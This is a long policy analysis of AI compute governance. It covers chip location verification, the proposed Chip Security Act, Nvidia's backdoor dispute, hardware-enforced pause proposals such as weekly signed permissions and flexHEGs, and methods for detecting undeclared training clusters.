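A simpler trick is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, but chips also go offline for innocent reasons. If 1% of 100,000 chips are off for repair on a given day, 200 stolen chips that stop replying won't stand out from those 1,000 until the repaired ones come back online. CSET would therefore supplement the pings with physical inspections, a combination it judged more robust than having owners post chips in for checking or show them on video. It expects the system to produce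 leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the system's shortcomings have had too little attention.

The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is computing. In his opening statement at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A location check may not catch this, because those chips may be exactly where they should be. Nor can it distinguish a chip that is training a model from one that is forecasting the weather, since both sign a random number the same way. For anyone who worries more about dangerous AI than about China, this second gap is the biggest, because a training cluster can stay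 at its declared address, answer every ping and train whatever its owner likes.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 would make some of this compulsory. Its original text was strict, giving the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require every covered chip to have location verification before export. PolicyRisk's summary of the House version says the bill defines covered products by export category. Licence holders would have to promptly report any credible sign that a product was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Secretary would also have a year to study further security mechanisms, including what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale.

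Later drafts gave the Secretary more choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted the ping from a landmark server, a periodic audit or stocktake at the buyer's premises, a certificate from a company headquartered in the United States that it still had secure control of the chips, or another method the Secretary approved. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, examined in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), keeps this flexibility and extends the deadline to one year. Since one method is enough and the Commerce Department picks it, the law could take effect without any chip reporting its location.

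Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, noticed that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips into or out of the building first, so inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as they are in the nuclear field. The department could require this when it writes the detailed rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own engineers seem to have disagreed. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said company representatives had told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.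 CSET is closer to Foster's view and thinks the cost would be feasible, though not trivial. It would let companies try their own methods first and have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, choose among them after a test period.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott endorsed it and two related bills on 3 December. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to one is among the safest ways to get it passed. Both chambers still have to vote on this year's defence bill, and the president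 has to sign it.

The companion bills are much harsher. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would also address the remote use that Scott complained about. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines, including those from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

### Nvidia's position and the H20 dispute

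In late July 2025, while Congress was considering location checks for exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. Nvidia had made the H20 for Chinese data centres to stay within American export limits. The regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, a hidden way into the chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* describes the alleged backdoor as a switch that could disable the chip remotely.

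Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and pointed out that they run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He argued that a switch would give hackers a way in and that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). As a warning, he cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that was built to let officials read the messages. Reber had once worked on cybersecurity for the US government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), which is unlikely to have made his denial more persuasive in Beijing.

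Reber's argument is strong against remote switches and other locks that can stop a chip, because an attacker who captured one could turn off a hospital's scanner. It is weaker against a ping, in which the chip signs random numbers and so reveals its rough location. An attacker who captured the landmark server would learn that location but couldn't stop the chip. Reber's post objected to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia preferred software features that the user controls.

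Nvidia introduced software of roughly this kind in 2025. Its Fleet Intelligence tool estimates a chip's location from data about the server and from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), and it is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits. Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were all H100s, a single developer could use that many for one month-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

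Nvidia had treated the user's consent as the difference between a feature and a backdoor. Within about a year, these customers had to consent as a condition of doing business. They still know what the software is for, so it does differ from a secret switch.

The Chinese regulator's suspicion is harder to dispel than Reber's post suggests, because a company can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden features. The regulator also had public grounds for worry, since the bill to put location verification into exported chips had been introduced more than two months earlier. Publishing the design of the location software would help outside engineers check that the software only signs numbers, but it wouldn't show them what else the hardware can do. This distrust pushes Chinese buyers towards Huawei, whose chips will never respond to location checks from an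 American landmark server.

### Whose consent counts

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 5,000 Nvidia chips to rent out. It has reservations about the location software but signs the contract. The Malaysian government is not a party to the contract, and no American law requires anyone to consult it. Two years later, the company sells half the chips to another firm in Kuala Lumpur. The American rules still apply, because the committee's text covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports.

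A lawyer for the Commerce Department could defend all this as ordinary trade law. States have long decided what may leave their territory, and a country that sells missiles commonly insists on checking later where they are. The buyer had already promised not to send the chips to China, and the ping only checks whether it kept that promise. An honest owner loses only a little network traffic and some privacy, and the chips keep running whatever the server finds. A buyer who objects can buy elsewhere, and if Malaysia dislikes the terms, it can forbid its companies to accept them. On this view, the Chinese government has even less reason to complain, since nobody owes it American chips.

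The opposing case is that buyers have few alternatives, since most AI chips are Nvidia's and the most advanced ones all depend on ASML's machines. Under the MATCH Act, allied governments would get 150 days to bring their own export controls into line, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The United States would then set terms for Dutch sellers as well as its own, and refusing those terms would mean doing without leading AI hardware. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in saying so, but a government without that interest could make the same complaint.

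The terms also change after the buyer has come to depend on the supply. Nvidia made the H20 to comply with the rules, but in April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it anyway. The company expected to write off up to $5.5 billion on the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that in December 2025 President Trump said he would let the more powerful H200 into China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. In July 2026 the BIS eased controls on the United Arab Emirates in recognition of its support for American security interests, including a military operation. A government that can tighten a rule for safety can also relax it for money or as a reward, and its trading partners will plan for that.

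The rules also treat owners differently. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. Under the July 2025 draft, an American company with a data centre in Malaysia could have certified its own chips, while a Malaysian competitor would have needed an audit, a ping or another method approved by the Secretary. US authority now covers remote access to chips as well as their location. Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide, and Martin notes that Malaysia and Singapore are subject to them. US rules may therefore determine whether a Malaysian company can rent computing time to a Chinese one, even when both companies and the chips are outside the United States.

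The trade lawyer seems right that reporting a location is a modest condition, but wrong about the power behind it. Many buyers would accept the condition even from a seller with plenty of competitors. They have to accept it here because the United States can deny the next generation of chips to almost anyone, and it had that power before any chip reported its location. It doesn't need a kill switch, because chips wear out and become obsolete, and a cloud company that loses its supplier will fall behind within a few years even if all its machines keep running. This is slow but unilateral power over other people's computing. It falls well short of a pivotal act because it can delay the Chinese developers it is aimed at but leaves American laboratories free to build whatever they like.

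### The six questions

1. Who agreed to it? The buyer did, with few alternatives. Its government didn't, except in the thin sense of not forbidding the purchase.

2. Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? A reply that arrives in time is close to a plain fact. Silence or a late reply needs interpretation, and the interpreter matters. Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be reporting, which gives it a reason to be lenient. CSET therefore recommends that an independent body run the servers, and that a single organisation keep track of where each chip belongs, even after several resales. The independent body would need certification from the BIS, so it would be independent of the seller but not of the seller's government.

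3. Who acts? The United States can prosecute, fine and refuse licences at home. Abroad, it depends on the owner or the host state to let an inspector through the door. If both refuse, it can stop selling to them, but the missing chips stay missing.

4. Could one actor do it alone? One nearly does already. The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan to keep chip-making machines scarce, but it can set the conditions on Nvidia's chips without consulting anyone. In practice it also relies on Nvidia, which supplies the software and would normally hold the public keys.

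5. Does it reach those who refused? It reaches foreign companies that never dealt with an American official, through the rules on resale. It doesn't reach Huawei's chips, and a smuggler can escape the ping by pulling out a cable. A state determined to build dangerous AI would be among the first to do that.

6. Can it be undone? The rule can go as fast as it came, as the reversals over Chinese sales show. The information is another matter. An organisation that knows where each exported chip belongs has the addresses of most large AI clusters outside the United States and China, and a later government could use that list to plan sabotage or an air strike as easily as an audit.

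## A weekly permission to run for all large AI hardware

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin proposed a "soft pause" in which hardware would stop within a week unless several international bodies allowed it to continue. Unlike a chip that reports its location and keeps running whatever the report shows, this hardware would reveal nothing about itself. The idea is surprising from the founder of defensive acceleration, and he would turn to it only if legal liability proved too weak.

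The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, such as when an AI close to superintelligence starts doing things that could lead to catastrophe. A developer that lost 90 to 99% of its chips would need 10 to 100 times as long for each training run. Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He calls the pause a stopgap, because he expects a laptop to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

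### One permission for every machine

Each new industrial AI machine would contain a small trusted chip. Once a week, three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each sign a message meaning "run until next week". The chip would check the signatures, and if any of the three was missing when the week ran out, the machine would stop. Buterin doesn't name the bodies. He would exempt consumer devices, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to them.

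The bodies use a permission that expires, rather than an order to stop, because the owner controls what information reaches the machine and could block the order. An owner who blocks a permission only stops his own machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason while describing a more general lock, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

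Every machine accepts the same signatures, so the bodies can't let one run without letting them all run. They might still try to sign in secret and pass the signatures only to a favoured army, while everyone else's machines shut down. To prevent this, Buterin's design includes an option for machines to also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter. Anyone could then use the signatures.

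Buterin cares about this partly because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws. It also protects countries from one another. Nobody could sell an exemption, as the United States in effect did with Nvidia's H200. Buterin contrasts his scheme with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept a limit on its hardware. If somebody has to impose limits, Buterin would rather they apply to everyone equally.

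The drawback is that the bodies can't single out an offender. If one company starts a forbidden training run, they can either let it continue or shut down every large AI machine on Earth that has the lock, including those used to forecast storms and read hospital scans. They would hesitate to do that over a single offence, and the company would know it.

Buterin's scheme would also give the weekly permission to missing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the report by Petrie and colleagues, considers a government that hides some of its chips and claims to have lost them. If each chip needed its own licence, the authorities could refuse to license the missing ones, which would reassure everyone if the loss was genuine.

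A pause that applied equally to every country would also hurt some more than others. A country with a large stock of old, unlocked chips would lose less than one that had just filled its data centres with new ones, and a country that was behind in AI might welcome the pause. Although the signers couldn't single out a country, they could choose when to stop everyone, and the timing might strongly favour some countries.

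### How many bodies should have to sign?

In Critch's network of pulse emitters, the owners had to agree before anything fired, so a disagreement left the target running. Under the weekly permission, a disagreement stops all the hardware. If machines need k signatures out of n, any n − k + 1 bodies can halt them all by refusing to sign. One body is enough when all three of three signatures are required, and it takes two when only two of three are required.

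The choice matters because a body can make two kinds of mistake. It can withhold its signature when nothing is wrong, through a technical fault or a political quarrel, or it can sign when a halt is needed. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose each body has a 0.1% chance of wrongly withholding in any given week, and a 20% chance of wrongly signing when the danger is real. If the bodies err independently, the chances for Buterin's rule are

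wrong halt within a year: 1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

needed halt fails: 0.2³ = 0.8%

If two of the three bodies must sign, the hardware halts wrongly only when two bodies fail to sign in the same week, which is very unlikely. But a needed halt fails whenever two of them wrongly sign. The table also includes a third rule with more bodies.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Bodies that can halt everything | Wrong halt within a year | Needed halt fails |
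|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | any one | 14% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | any two | 0.02% | 10.4% |
| 4 of 5 | any two | 0.05% | 0.7% |

On these numbers, Buterin's rule would shut down the world's AI hardware by mistake about once every six or seven years, so it would suit someone who fears a missed halt far more than a false one. A four-out-of-five rule would make both errors less likely. But as with the keys to Critch's network, extra bodies help much less if they all rely on the same evidence.

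The 20% figure may also be too optimistic. A body that has signed every week for years will probably automate its signature, and then a halt happens only if somebody intervenes. A one-year pause also requires refusing 52 times in a row while companies lose money and complain to their governments. If all three bodies must sign, a single body can keep the pause going by continuing to refuse, but if two signatures are enough, a pause that rests on two refusals ends as soon as either body gives in.

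Giving every signing body a veto also invites extortion, since one could refuse to sign until it got its way on trade or a border dispute. *International Security Applications* addresses this by requiring every approving state to sign a change to the rules but letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules, so that no single state can block an extension. The report also considers keeping the veto, on the grounds that AI development may affect everyone's survival and should therefore have every major state's consent. A veto seems more acceptable if it stops only machines used for research and leaves those that run existing AI services under separate, permanent rules. Buterin's scheme doesn't make this distinction, and adding it would probably do more to make a halt politically possible than any change in the number of signatures.

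### How much of the hardware exists

Nobody makes a chip with this lock. A year before Buterin's essay, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed the more general idea of using features on AI chips to manage national security risks.

The flexHEG reports of 2025 describe a much more detailed design, in which a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" can keep a running count of the computing that went into a model and pass it from machine to machine as a signed receipt. A developer could then prove that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The processor can also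 enforce rules, and it can block the chip unless the owner installs a newly signed update about every three months.

A flexHEG could therefore stop training runs above some limit and leave everything else running, which Buterin's all-or-nothing signature can't do. But it has to identify a forbidden run using only information available on the device, and Petrie and colleagues concede that some important facts aren't available there. For example, when someone uses the hardware to search for software flaws, it can't detect whether they plan to fix the flaws or exploit them.

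The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) promised that the technology would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues had retreated from that promise. They thought early versions would need occasional inspections, and that inspectors would need a register of who owned the devices and where they were. Buterin likewise expects random inspections to check that the locks are in place.

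A different design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would put thousands of tiny "security blocks" inside the chip, each controlling a small but essential operation. A block's allowance starts at zero, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the operation. Even 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

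This design lacks the all-or-nothing property Buterin most wanted. Each licence is tied to a random number from one particular block, so the signers would have to approve every chip separately and could leave some out. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion licences for each renewal, whereas Buterin's scheme needs three signatures. The separate licences would also show the signers how many chips were running. *Crypto-fed Computation*, a forum post with a similar idea, counts such monitoring as an advantage, since whoever supplies the keys knows how many each recipient gets. Buterin's broadcast protects privacy well because it gives the signers no information about anyone, but this also means it can't help them catch cheats.

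As of spring 2026, the engineering needed for these proposals was unfinished. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty mechanisms and put hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature. The review rated on-chip metering, including the allowance in Petrie's blocks, as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the chips would then take four years to become common.

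If the firms had begun in December 2026, the lock would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The critics who persuaded Buterin to consider a pause thought superintelligence likely by about the start of 2031, so on their timetable the lock would come too late. A lock in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would be quicker. Petrie describes an earlier firmware proposal, which uses security hardware already in chips, as the fastest way to get an off-switch. But a firmware lock would be easier to break, and if it mainly restrained honest owners, it might be of little use even as a stopgap.

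### Abuse, stolen keys and older chips

Nvidia's objection that an attacker could capture a remote switch applies here too. Buterin's switch would at least be public, unlike the backdoor China suspected in the H20, and China might have a say in one of the signing bodies. But whoever controls the signing keys would still have a great deal of power. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, places authority over licensed hardware in the signing key. Petrie and colleagues agree that such a global scheme could be badly abused. They would require several major states to approve any rule. They also argue that if governments came to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they would impose some control anyway, probably a more intrusive kind.

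That is a fair reply to the fear that one government will use the lock against its enemies, and the all-or-nothing signature strengthens the reply. But the bodies could still jointly stop everybody for a bad reason. The companion report suggests a fallback, which it compares to a bill of rights. Machines in small clusters, or running software the authorities had already approved, would keep working without a fresh permission. The flexHEG reports say this would be very hard to build into early versions.

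A thief who obtained enough signing keys could permit machines to run forever, and somebody who destroyed enough of them could stop the machines permanently. Requiring signatures from all three keys, rather than any two, makes theft harder, but losing a single key would then stop the machines permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several countries, secure hardware to hold the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys would limit the damage from a theft, but it doesn't fit Buterin's scheme, because signers could then choose which batches to favour.

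Old chips without the lock are the hardest problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the unlocked share will fall as new hardware spreads. This is true, but the fall will be slow. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the lock, and nobody throws an old chip away. The unlocked share then halves each year, so a halt could cut computing power by 90% only after four years, and by 99% only after seven.

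Even a 99% cut may leave enough hardware for large training runs. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% would be 200,000. Gathered in one place, they could complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time in about a month. Someone would have to find those machines, and the pause would give their owners a strong reason to hide them.

The lock also cannot restrain a state that makes its own chips without it. In a report by Coinlive, one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, which he thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. According to Asianet Newsable, he was still proposing emergency controls of this kind in December 2025, as an alternative to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to building large data centres. The critic seems half right.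 Machines that have the locks can be stopped without military force, but somebody has to get every factory to install them. A country that refuses can be persuaded, cut off from supplies or attacked, as with any other rule about chips.

A lock can even help a cheat. *International Security Applications* models two rival states that have agreed to restrict AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and the first state to break out wins with probability p. Breaking out then pays only if

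W × (1 − q) × p > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state would need more than a 74% chance of winning for breaking out to be worthwhile. A lock could raise that chance, because the state that escaped it would be racing while its rivals' machines were still off. For this reason the report leans towards agreements that only verify what chips are doing, which the other side can abandon as soon as it detects cheating. Buterin's three bodies could let everyone's machines run again by signing, but if all three have to sign, the cheat's friends could keep the machines off by persuading one of them to refuse. But states that had agreed to halt most of the world's AI would presumably put the risk of catastrophe well above 10%. If they put it above one in three, breaking out wouldn't be worthwhile in this model even for a state that was certain to win.

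### The six questions

1. Who agreed to it? The chipmakers would have to, along with the few governments that can compel them. A buyer would accept the lock with the purchase, probably with no unlocked alternative of the same quality. Buterin wants states to cooperate on equal terms but leaves open how many must join before the locks go in.

2. Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? Nobody has to. The bodies judge whether AI in general has become too dangerous, which avoids accusing anyone but is a much vaguer question than whether a cluster is missing from a register.

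3. Who acts? The machines stop by themselves when the signatures run out. People still have to inspect them to make sure that the locks are there, and the host state can keep the inspectors out.

4. Could one actor do it alone? With three out of three, any one body could halt nearly all the locked hardware in the world, though it couldn't start it again alone or keep its own machines running. That is close to a pivotal act in scale and in who decides, but a halt of a year or two only postpones the danger. Requiring two refusals would remove the unilateral power.

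5. Does it reach those who refused? It reaches any owner whose machine has the lock, whatever the owner or the owner's government thinks of the scheme. It misses old chips, consumer chips and the output of any factory that stays out.

6. Can it be undone? Three signatures would bring everything back, far faster than anyone could rebuild a bombed data centre. The exception is a lost key. In Petrie's design the factory wires the matching public keys into the chip, so if one of the three bodies collapsed and its key disappeared, the machines would stay off.

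## Finding a training cluster that nobody has declared

Location checks miss chips that never reply, and a weekly permission can't stop a machine that lacks the lock, so somebody has to look for such machines from outside. Suppose a company has networked 100,000 H100s in a building abroad without telling the body that requires registration. At full theoretical speed, the cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above that size.

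A site like this is hard to keep secret. Its machines draw about 100 MW, based on the figure of 10 MW per 10,000 H100s in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Cooling and other overheads bring the site's total to about 130 MW, based on the typical ratio in Epoch AI's *introducing the frontier data centers hub*. That is enough power for roughly 130,000 American homes. Building and equipping the site costs nearly $4 billion.

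Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI treaties. To find hidden sites, six would use satellites and five would protect whistleblowers, while two include no means of finding such sites. According to their comparison, the 2025 verification study by Harack and colleagues proposes using satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, whistleblowers, interviews and challenge inspections.

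In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three are technical, and use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The technical layers mostly help at sites that inspectors can enter, and the researchers expect cheats to be able to get round them until engineers have done much more work. They consider satellite images a useful supplement to the six layers.

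### Following the chips and the electricity

Investigators would probably start by collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then comparing each buyer's purchases with its declarations. The companies' home governments can demand complete records, but Scher and colleagues expect international inspectors to be limited to spot checks.

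Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could also trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

Smugglers moved some of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's AI computing power. Customs data provided one clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A mismatch like this shows roughly how much hardware went missing and by what route, but not which building it ended up in.

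Electricity use is more closely tied to a place. AI chips run day and night, so the power company would see a large, nearly constant demand, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 MW. A foreign government can't read the meters without the power company's help, although Scher and colleagues think states would share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre.

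### What outsiders can see from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use this. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Then they estimate how much power the computing equipment uses:

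computing power draw = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. At one Google building in Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of power draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the imagined site, that means a range of about 70 to 140 MW.

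Some estimates have been much worse. Analysts once put a single Microsoft building at 1.5 GW because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is close in size to the imagined site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. The analysts worked out when each building opened from clues such as coloured traces of turning fans, vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked in front. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has a little over a million H100-equivalents.

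But Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger. Work began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced the completion of one building. Epoch AI also used a published figure for how full the server racks were. For a secret site, analysts would have to guess that figure, and probably the type of chip as well. Horinger's Huawei chips use about 2 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as H100s would. An analyst who saw the same cooling towers but assumed the chips were H100s would therefore estimate about twice the site's real computing capacity.

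Finding the right building is harder than measuring it. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. For example, in April 2025 the company building a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The study puts the price of commercial images at between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One pass over China would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre and nearly $3 billion at $300. Counting a data centre's fans requires sharp images, which are more expensive.

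Analysts usually start from a tip. For example, Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centres in a Mississippi county, looked there for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest isn't secret but falls outside the database's focus on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States.

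Thermal images can help show whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI sometimes gets them from drones. A hostile state can close its airspace to drones and aircraft, but it can't stop satellites from passing overhead.

### People who know about the site

Even a perfect image of a data centre's roof wouldn't show whether the computers inside were training a new model or running an old one. Someone who works there might know, and intelligence agencies can recruit that person or intercept the company's messages. Baker and colleagues note that one state may be able to do this alone, but they consider its effectiveness unclear and its results hard for third parties to verify. Scher and colleagues warn that spying may not be feasible inside military facilities.

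Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and Baker and colleagues describe it as ready to implement. How well it works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. As an illustration, suppose each employee has a 0.2% chance of reporting the site in any year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

with 500 employees: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

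with 50 employees: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%.

A state that picked its staff for loyalty and threatened their families could push both figures much lower. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect a ban only in a world that already fears superintelligence, where some of the people on a secret project would share that fear. They rate whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 chips, but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities. Interviews could also reveal a site, for instance when a cooling engineer's account doesn't match the company's, but interviewees can lie.

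### Going inside

An inspection can settle whether a building contains the chips, because racks of servers are unmistakable from inside. Scher and colleagues would therefore use the other methods to choose which buildings to visit. In a challenge inspection, one state demands access to a suspected site in another state, whether or not anyone has declared it. The other state can still refuse entry, but Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal as a breach in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming that a state that refuses is hiding a violation.

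Inspectors wouldn't easily learn what the chips had computed before the inspection. That matters less for an undeclared cluster than for a registered one, because failing to register the cluster is already an offence.

### How small a site can investigators find?

| H100-equivalents | Power | What stands outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | under 3 hours |
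| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a chiller plant, unusually large for the building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 117 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. That threshold comes from a single study, in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out even a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, though hiding one that large would be difficult.

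The last column shows why Scher and colleagues chose their timetable for bringing existing clusters under monitoring. They want clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and everything above 16 within two years. Nearly every deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run. The exception is the biggest site, which could finish one by midday on the first day.

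### Why the search widens

The 16-chip limit makes sense only while 16 chips are too few to do much harm, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. If the compute required for a given ability falls threefold a year, a job that needs 16 chips now will need

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 of a chip

in three years. Threefold is roughly what Epoch AI estimated in 2024, when it found that the requirement halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, sets this beside two estimates from 2025. Gundlach and colleagues also arrived at about threefold, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold, which would bring the 16 chips down to a quarter of one.

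The same arithmetic applies to large sites. If the number of chips needed for the same work falls threefold a year, work that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four. By then, it would no longer require a site that satellites can pick out and could run at one with the same chillers as a hotel.

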